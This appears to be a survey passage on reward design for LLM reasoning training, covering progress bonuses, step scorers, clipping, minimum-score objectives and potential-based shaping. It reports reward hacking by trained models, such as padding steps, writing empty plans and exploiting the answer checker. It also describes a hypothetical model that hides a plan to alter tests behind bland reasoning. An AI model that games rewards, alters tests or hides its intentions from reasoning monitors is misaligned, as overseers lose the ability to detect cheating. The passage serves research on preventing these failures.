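SCoRe compares two complete answers, but a model can stop at many points in a long chain of reasoning. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, first tested whether models use long reasoning well. They divided the reasoning of a version of DeepSeek-R1 wherever it wrote words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". On problems where it wrote more than 40 such stretches, its accuracy did not rise steadily as it continued, and sometimes fell. Stopping it earlier and taking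 the most common of several sampled answers worked better.

Their training method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), pays a bonus for each stretch of reasoning equal to the change it makes in the model's chance of answering correctly:

bonus = J(after the stretch) − J(before the stretch)

The researchers cut the reasoning off, insert a message saying that time is up, and have the model answer at once. They repeat this several times and estimate J as the share of right answers. One version uses 20 answers per cut-off point, which gives a typical error of about 0.11 when the chance of a right answer is near a half.

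Suppose J is 0.10 before any reasoning, then 0.35, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70 after each of four stretches of reasoning. The bonuses are the changes in J: 0.25, 0, −0.10 and 0.45. The intermediate values cancel when the bonuses are added, leaving 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, so a model gains nothing by abandoning a good answer and then returning to it. The question sets the starting value, so the model can't raise its total by starting badly, as a SCoRe model trained on the sum could.

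Qu and colleagues add these bonuses to the reward for the final answer without subtracting a penalty at the end, so a good final answer counts twice. In the earlier example, this double counting made the agent think too long because each computation also carried a penalty. MRT has a limit of 16,000 tokens but no penalty per token, so counting the answer twice doesn't change which reasoning is best, and the total doesn't directly reward reaching the answer sooner.

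In practice, the method differs slightly from this sum. The model continues from reasoning that an earlier version of itself wrote, cut off at a random point, and gets one combined bonus at the end, so it earns credit only for what it adds.

Qu and colleagues trained two small models and averaged their accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview |
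|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 54.5% |
| Reward for the final answer | 46.0% | 55.0% |
| Reward for the final answer, with a penalty for length | not tested | 50.8% |
| Reward for the final answer, with the progress bonus | 47.1% | 55.9% |

The bonus made the gain from training two to three times as large, but the gains were still just 2.2 and 1.4 points. Answers were only slightly shorter than with ordinary training, at around 5,000 tokens. The length penalty shortened them more but reduced accuracy. When Qu and colleagues sampled several answers and took a majority vote, MRT needed 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary training for the same accuracy.

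*MRT online*, CMU-AIRe's page for a model from a later open-source version of the training, reports gains about half as large as the paper's on the first of these models. Ordinary training added 0.48 points and MRT added 1.20, compared with 1.1 and 2.2 in the paper.

The page also covers a version that rewards the model after every stretch instead of once at the end, which should help with the credit problem. It gained only 0.62 points. Each estimate of the chance of success came from four sampled answers, so when that chance is near a half, the estimate is typically off by 0.25, which is probably more than most stretches change it. When the bonuses are added up, the middle estimates cancel and their errors cancel with them, but the errors remain in each stretch's bonus, which was meant to show whether that stretch helped.

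### Charging for length

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, put the penalty for thinking back in. They took their reward for a chain of reasoning from Russell and Wefald's value of computation:

reward = log P(right answer, after reasoning) − log P(right answer, without reasoning) − 0.1 × tokens

P is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. If reasoning raises P from 0.2 to 0.9, the gain is 1.5, which offsets the penalty for 15 tokens. A chain of 60 tokens would have a reward of −4.5, even though it turned a likely failure into a likely success.

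Negative rewards do no harm here because the training only compares chains. The model writes four chains for each question, the program discards those with below-average rewards, and the model learns to imitate the rest. The probability of the right answer without reasoning is the same for all four, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A chain that is 50 tokens longer than another must make the right answer about 150 times as probable to get the same reward. So among chains that make the right answer fairly likely, the shortest gets the highest reward.

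De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning chains, of any length, that led to right answers. The tests covered science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

| Model | Accuracy with STaR | Accuracy with the new reward | Tokens with STaR | Tokens with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4% | 50.1% | 223 | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 63.5% | 215 | 146 |

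The new reward cut token use by 23% on the smaller model and 32% on the larger, with no loss of accuracy. On a test outside the training subjects, it cut token use by 36% and 28% respectively, but the larger model's accuracy fell from 40.2% to 36.4%.

A model that had learned to judge the value of thinking would shorten its reasoning most on easy questions. De Sabbata and colleagues counted a question as easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. After training with the new reward, the smaller model wrote half as much on easy questions as on hard ones, compared with two-thirds as much after training with STaR. The larger model wrote 36% less on easy questions than on hard ones with either method. With the new reward, it had learned to write less in general but had not become better at telling when reasoning was needed.

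*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the use of log-probabilities. It compared several rewards based on the probability a model assigns to the reference answer, and only the log-probability worked well in every setting. Plain probabilities failed on long answers. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Raising each token's probability to 0.6 makes it about 10⁻²², which is still effectively zero, but the natural logarithm rises from −69 to −51.

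### Rewards for progress in 2026

Several 2026 papers reward progress at each step. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how likely the verified answer becomes after each step. This needs no second model to grade the steps, but it takes many extra calculations. With 8 questions, 8 chains per question and 10 steps per chain, the answer must be evaluated 640 times.

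*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar measure to decide which steps to penalize for length. A step's reward is its "monotone" gain in the log-probability of the right answer, and a step that adds nothing new gets zero. A model could collect such a reward repeatedly by lowering and then raising that probability, unless each gain is measured from the highest level so far rather than from the previous step. Even then, a model that reaches the right answer and later abandons it keeps the reward it earned, but the method covers this case by also rewarding a correct final answer.

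*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) cuts a chain of thought off at several lengths and grades the answer each time. Each right answer earns 1. The model also gains λ when further reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, and loses λ when it does the reverse. With four cut-offs, a model that is right at all of them earns 4, and one that is wrong only at the first earns 3 + λ. Unless the first cut-off also has a progress reward, λ must stay below 1, or the model can get at least as much reward by starting with a wrong answer. Grading at every length also rewards the model for finding the answer early, which MRT does not do directly.

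*SHAPE* (2026) starts from the 1999 theorem but uses a discount that depends on the length of each stretch of reasoning. If this discount applies only to the bonuses, the potentials no longer cancel exactly. With a discount of 0.95, a stretch that keeps the potential at 0.9 loses 0.045, while one that keeps it at 0.1 loses 0.005. This penalizes the model for continuing to reason once it has nearly solved the problem. The penalty can change which reasoning is best, but in a way the designer wants. In the paper's tests, accuracy was higher and the model used far fewer tokens.

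The cancelling can also make step-by-step rewards unnecessary. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses another model's score for the reasoning so far as the potential. The bonuses add up to the score of the finished response, so the program can skip the intermediate scores. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this total unless a matching amount is subtracted at the end.

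### Rewards for revision in 2026

Models still tend to keep their first answer. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) finds the same problem in models that work with images. These models so rarely correct a wrong answer that reinforcement learning has almost no successful corrections to reward, and the paper creates more of them from pairs of attempts. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses no bonus and instead trains a model to prefer a corrected step to one that carries an error forward.

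Rewarding a change of answer whether or not it helped has failed much as the fixed bonus did in the running example. Some designers want a model's written reasoning to matter to its answer, so they reward the model if its answer changes when a program removes part of the reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) tested two such rewards, and the models wrote less informative reasoning, which leaves the final answer closer to a guess. A random guess among four options differs from the previous guess three times out of four, whatever the program removed. Under the two rewards, only 27% and 30% of the chains of reasoning explicitly derived the final answer, against 74% with the paper's own reward.

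One fix is to reward good habits only when the final answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends this after a case in which an agent's reward for its behaviour kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adjusting the size of the rewards would only have moved the problem elsewhere. But this fix wouldn't stop a model from deliberately giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it, because the final answer would still be right.

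*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a model for correcting a wrong answer, and penalises useless revisions mildly and harmful ones heavily. A model that writes a wrong answer and then fixes it therefore gets a higher reward than one that is right at once and makes no revision, because both get the reward for accuracy but only the first gets the bonus for the correction. An earlier stage of training teaches the model to answer well the first time, but the revision stage doesn't reward the first answer.

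Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, reward a model for its first answer and for judging correctly whether to change it. They wanted to address models' tendency to give in too easily, whether or not the opposing argument is sound. They tested two models by showing them arguments against the models' answers. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B 25.1%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, the figures were 84.1% and 93.2%.

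In their training, the model answers a question and then argues against its own answer without seeing the correct one. It then judges whether the answer proposed in the objection is correct, and answers the question again. The model earns 1 for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct judgment. It loses 0.5 if it abandons a correct answer, or if it rejects a correct objection and ends up wrong. If the first answer and the objection are both wrong, a correct final answer earns 2, because the model has to work it out afresh.

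The model trains on the total for the whole exchange, so the exploit that SCoRe avoids could occur here. The table gives the totals when the ruling is right.

| First answer | Objection's answer | Final answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Right | Right or wrong | Wrong | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 |
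| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.1 |

A deliberately wrong first answer earns at most as much as a right one, and matches it only if the objection is also wrong. If the reward for working out the answer from scratch were 2.5 instead of 2, a deliberately wrong first answer could earn more than a right one.

Abbasloo and Cheng tested the trained models against eleven strong outside models that argued with their answers. Compared with models that had ordinary training, Qwen gave up right answers 25.3 percentage points less often and Gemma 36.1 points less often, and their first answers were no less accurate. Models trained with SCoRe gave up right answers about as often as untrained ones. This is not very surprising, because SCoRe trains a model to recheck its work after a general warning, not to weigh a specific argument. When Abbasloo and Cheng removed the content of the objections, along with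 the rewards that depended on it, between half and two thirds of the improvement disappeared.

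## 2024 to 2026: when summed scores for reasoning steps train the wrong reasoning

Progress bonuses take many extra answers to compute. A step scorer, or process reward model, avoids this by having a second model read a chain of reasoning and grade each step, usually with a number between 0 and 1. Training on the sum of these grades has failed in much the same way as the reward that made the bicycle ride in circles.

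### What a step scorer learns

A scorer learns from reasoning steps that have been labelled right or wrong. Labelling steps by hand is expensive. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model do it. The model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics question, and the researchers kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. The model then wrote eight continuations from the end of every step. A step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. The scorer learned to predict these labels from the question and the reasoning so far.

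Such a label shows that the model can still solve the problem, but not whether the step helped. Suppose each continuation has a 30% chance of reaching the right answer, so at least one of the eight succeeds 94% of the time. If the model then adds a useless sentence, the chance stays at 30% and the new step is just as likely to be labeled correct. The score therefore behaves like a potential rather than a change in potential. An agent that receives this score at every step can earn more by not finishing, like the car that avoided its goal because it was rewarded for its distance from the valley floor.

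Step scorers work well for choosing among finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built one from steps people had labelled. Given 1,024 answers to each question in a mathematics test, it chose a correct one for 62.6% of the questions, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single answer. Problems arise when a model trains on the scores, because it can then change what it writes to suit the scorer.

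### Why the sum pays for padding

Suppose a model solves a problem in three useful steps, each scored 0.95, for a total of 2.85. If it writes ten trivial steps scored 0.9 each instead, the total is 9. Gao and colleagues gave a right final answer a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1, so the short solution gets 7.85 if its answer is right, and the long one gets 9 even if its answer is wrong. Every further trivial step adds another 0.9.

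They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on this reward. Its answers grew longer and had more and more steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one example, the model began with five plausible steps, which scored between 0.98 and 0.93, and later wrote steps such as "Step ready", which scored 0.12, for a total reward of 146. The padding scored low, but each step still added to the total, so about eight such steps earned as much as one good one. After one pass through the training questions, the model's test accuracy had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%.

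Dividing the total by the number of steps would fix the first example, since ten steps at 0.9 have a lower average than three at 0.95. But padding can also raise the average. A chain with scores of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.95 averages 0.83, and adding seven trivial steps at 0.9 raises this to 0.88. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a correct solution often enough, averaging ranked the padded version above the original, and so did a fixed penalty per step. *rePIRL* (2026) still uses the average to reduce reward hacking, though it does so when training the scorer itself.

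Another option is to reward each milestone only once, so that the agent gains nothing by repeating it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards that language models write for other agents, points out that a one-time bonus can still change which course of action an agent prefers.

### Clipping the scores or paying their differences

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies that limit the total. The first, Clip, replaces the score rₖ of step k with

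reward for step k = min(rₖ − η, 0)

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses. If η is 0.9, a step with a score of 0.9 or more earns nothing, and "Step ready" loses 0.78. No step can earn a positive reward, so padding is at best harmless.

The second remedy, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets nothing from the scorer, because the reward for the final answer already covers it, and the step before it keeps its whole score. For a chain of five steps, the rewards add up to

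(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₄) + r₄ + 0 = r₁

The scores r₂, r₃ and r₄ cancel, so only the first step's score remains. Ten trivial steps now earn 0.9 in total instead of 9. The scores also cancel when the sum starts at a later step. From step 3, for example, the sum is (r₃ − r₄) + r₄ = r₃. Every step before the last therefore trains on its own score plus the reward for the final answer, and later padding does not increase that total.

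Delta resembles the 1999 construction, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. If the potential were the negative of the score, and zero for the bare question and the finished answer, the model would receive the same differences one step later, plus a penalty of r₁ for the first step, and the total would be zero. When the model was about to write step 3, its remaining pseudorewards would add up to r₂, which it could no longer change. Under Delta, they add up to r₃, the score of the step it is about to write.

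A step with a higher score can therefore earn more total reward than a more useful one. With a weight of 5 on a right answer and 1 on each step's score, a step that scores 0.9 instead of 0.6 raises the expected total reward even if it lowers the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a higher score at any single step can't make up for a loss of more than 20 percentage points.

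The table gives the small model's results on a mathematics test. In the first column of results, the model always wrote its most probable next token, and in the second it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Most probable tokens | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Final answer and summed step scores (after one pass) | 11.2% | 14.7% |
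| Final answer and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Final answer and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Final answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Gao and colleagues then trained six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Using Clip and Delta together improved sampled answers by 0.4 to 1.8 points over training on the final answer alone. When the models instead chose the most probable token at each step, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9. Clip and Delta stopped the step scores from doing harm, but most of the improvement over the untrained models came from training on the final answer.

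### Taking the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trace the hacking to a mismatch between how step scores are used to choose among finished answers and how they are used in training. When people use a step scorer to choose an answer, they usually judge each one by its worst step, because one mistake can ruin a solution. Training instead adds the scores up. Cheng and colleagues therefore change the training objective to the lowest score in the chain. Steps up to and including the worst one receive its score as their return, and steps after it receive 0. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, each of the first three steps has a return of 0.2, and the fourth has a return of 0.

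Existing training programs add up rewards, so Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores:

weight of step k = exp(−rₖ/T) / (sum of exp(−rⱼ/T) over all steps j)

With their setting of T = 0.1, the step with a score of 0.2 gets about 99% of the weight in this example, so the weighted scores add up to almost exactly the minimum. The rest of the program stays the same.

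They compared the two methods on a chain of three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Their scorer gave wrong steps negative scores. Training on the sum of the scores made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the model could earn more reward by planning and never solving anything. Training on the minimum score made every step less likely, and the first wrong step most of all.

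Training with the sum of the step scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training with the minimum step score remained stable for more than 200 updates.

| Training reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average over five tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% |
| Final answer only | 48.3% |
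| Minimum step score only | 49.3% |
| Minimum step score, with right answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The models that trained with step scores also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one test. But Cheng and colleagues report each model's best saved version, which hides any later decline. The combined method's lead depends heavily on one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60%. On the other four tests, the three methods averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The combined method also led on two other models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

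The minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In every run that used step scores alone, the model eventually learned to earn high scores with wrong answers, in the main example after 270 updates. Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking:

- The model writes a plan and never carries it out. This happened under the sum.
- The model writes its whole answer as one enormous step. The program splits steps at blank lines, and the model learned to leave them out, because one way of comparing answers had penalized those with more steps.
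- The model writes "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The scorer grades each step without knowing what follows, so it rates a polite sentence highly even if no solution comes after it.

In another run, with the weight of the step scores doubled, the model began to exploit a weakness in the program that checks answers. It produced long, repetitive answers that the program marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried rejecting answers that repeated the same text, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

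### Limiting the damage or preserving the best policy

Using a potential solves a different problem from using the minimum. The table shows the reward each method would give for step scores, excluding any reward for the final answer. Clip uses a threshold of 0.9, and the last row uses the score as a potential that is zero at the start and the end.

| Method | Three useful steps at 0.95 | Ten trivial steps at 0.9 | Three steps, the second a hard one at 0.5 | "Thank you." at 0.98 |
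|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.85 | 9.00 | 2.40 | 0.98 |
| Clip | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Potential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward is the minimum step score, an extra step can never raise it, so padding no longer helps. But each step is another chance of a low score, so the model does best by leaving out anything difficult, and an empty reply gets the highest reward. The minimum limits how much a model can gain by exploiting the scorer's errors, but it still changes which answer is best. The potential adds the same amount to every chain's reward, so the answer that is best under the true reward stays best, even if the scorer is poor.

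That guarantee is useful only if there is a true reward. Cheng and colleagues had known answers for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems in the combined method, and for none when they trained on step scores alone. On a problem without a known answer, a potential that cancels completely would leave the model with nothing to learn from, whereas the minimum still gives it a signal. A designer who has answers to check can use the potential, but one without them has to use the scorer in place of the objective and can only limit how far the model exploits it.

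Many training programs give a language model a single total reward for the whole response. If a potential is zero at the end, it adds the same amount to that total for every response to a question, so it can help only if the program credits each stretch of reasoning separately. The bonus in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* differs between responses only because it leaves out the deduction at the end, although the paper includes a proof that the best policy stays the same.

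Other recent work recommends using potentials when rewards come from language models. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) has a language model rate an agent's situation between 0 and 1 and uses the rating as a potential. It advises designers to use this form or explain why they need another, because a bad rating used in another form can change the best policy. It also warns that the guarantee fails if more than about 1% of the ratings are malformed or out of range. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the 1999 proof for an agent whose only true reward is a bonus for success.

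### What developers use now

Developers often train language models by rewarding the final answer and leaving the steps ungraded. Cheng and colleagues write that developers of advanced models often train them on answers a program can check, and that DeepSeek R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5 learned to reason well this way. They also note that DeepSeek's own report lists step scorers among its unsuccessful attempts. *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives a weighted sum of step grades as a common formula, but claims only a general resemblance between it and DeepSeek-R1. Cheng and colleagues' account is more specific.

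The experiments support this practice, though not decisively. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the best use of step scores beat training on final answers by at most two points, and the simplest use did very badly. Cheng and colleagues gained more from step scores, but needed some known answers to keep training stable. Both groups used models with at most 7 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Step scores might help more in subjects where answers are harder to check.

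Rewarding only the final answer doesn't show which reasoning steps deserve credit, and *SHAPE* attributes inefficient exploration and overthinking to this problem. It reports that researchers have therefore increasingly used rules to compute a reward for each step. Its examples include the progress bonuses of Qu and colleagues, under which an emoji earns nothing unless it makes a correct answer more likely. *SHAPE* itself proposes such a method, so its account of the trend is not neutral.

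### Grading the reasoning also changes how it reads

A step scorer that never rewarded padding would still face a separate objection. Developers read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, to check whether it plans to cheat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines a model's monitorability as how reliably such checks can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

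Suppose a model is asked to fix a program but plans to alter the tests instead. A reasoning step that admits this might score 0.1, while a bland step might score 0.9. The model can then earn more reward by writing the bland step and still altering the tests. Training on these scores would teach the model to hide its plan rather than abandon it.

The loss could be serious because reasoning is a good source of evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations in 24 environments and finds that monitoring a model's reasoning is far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. OpenAI has since published results from these evaluations in the safety reports of several models, including o3 and GPT-5.4 Thinking.

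In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines bar automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. An ordinary step scorer would break this rule because it has to read the reasoning to score it.

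The evidence that grading causes this harm is weaker than the argument for it. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* (May 2026) disclosed that graders had mistakenly seen some models' reasoning during training. OpenAI fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. But the grading was limited, and OpenAI still expects that enough of it would make reasoning less informative, so it kept its policy against grading reasoning.

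Training on checkable answers may make reasoning harder to disguise. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a 2026 study that asked models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most of the more than 13 models managed this less than 10% of the time, and training on checkable answers cut that rate more than tenfold. The study tested whether models can control their reasoning on request, not whether training with a grader would gradually change it.

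A potential would weaken this objection without removing it. Its rewards add up to the same total for a candid chain as for a bland one, so the best policy gets no extra reward for hiding anything. During training, though, each step's credit still depends on how the scorer rates it, and a model that stops learning early could keep writing bland steps.

Progress bonuses avoid most of the difficulty if the program grades only the answers that the model gives when interrupted, because the model then gains nothing from wording that doesn't lead to better answers. A penalty per token also doesn't require a grader to read the reasoning, but it rewards the model for writing less, which could remove some of the text that monitors rely on.
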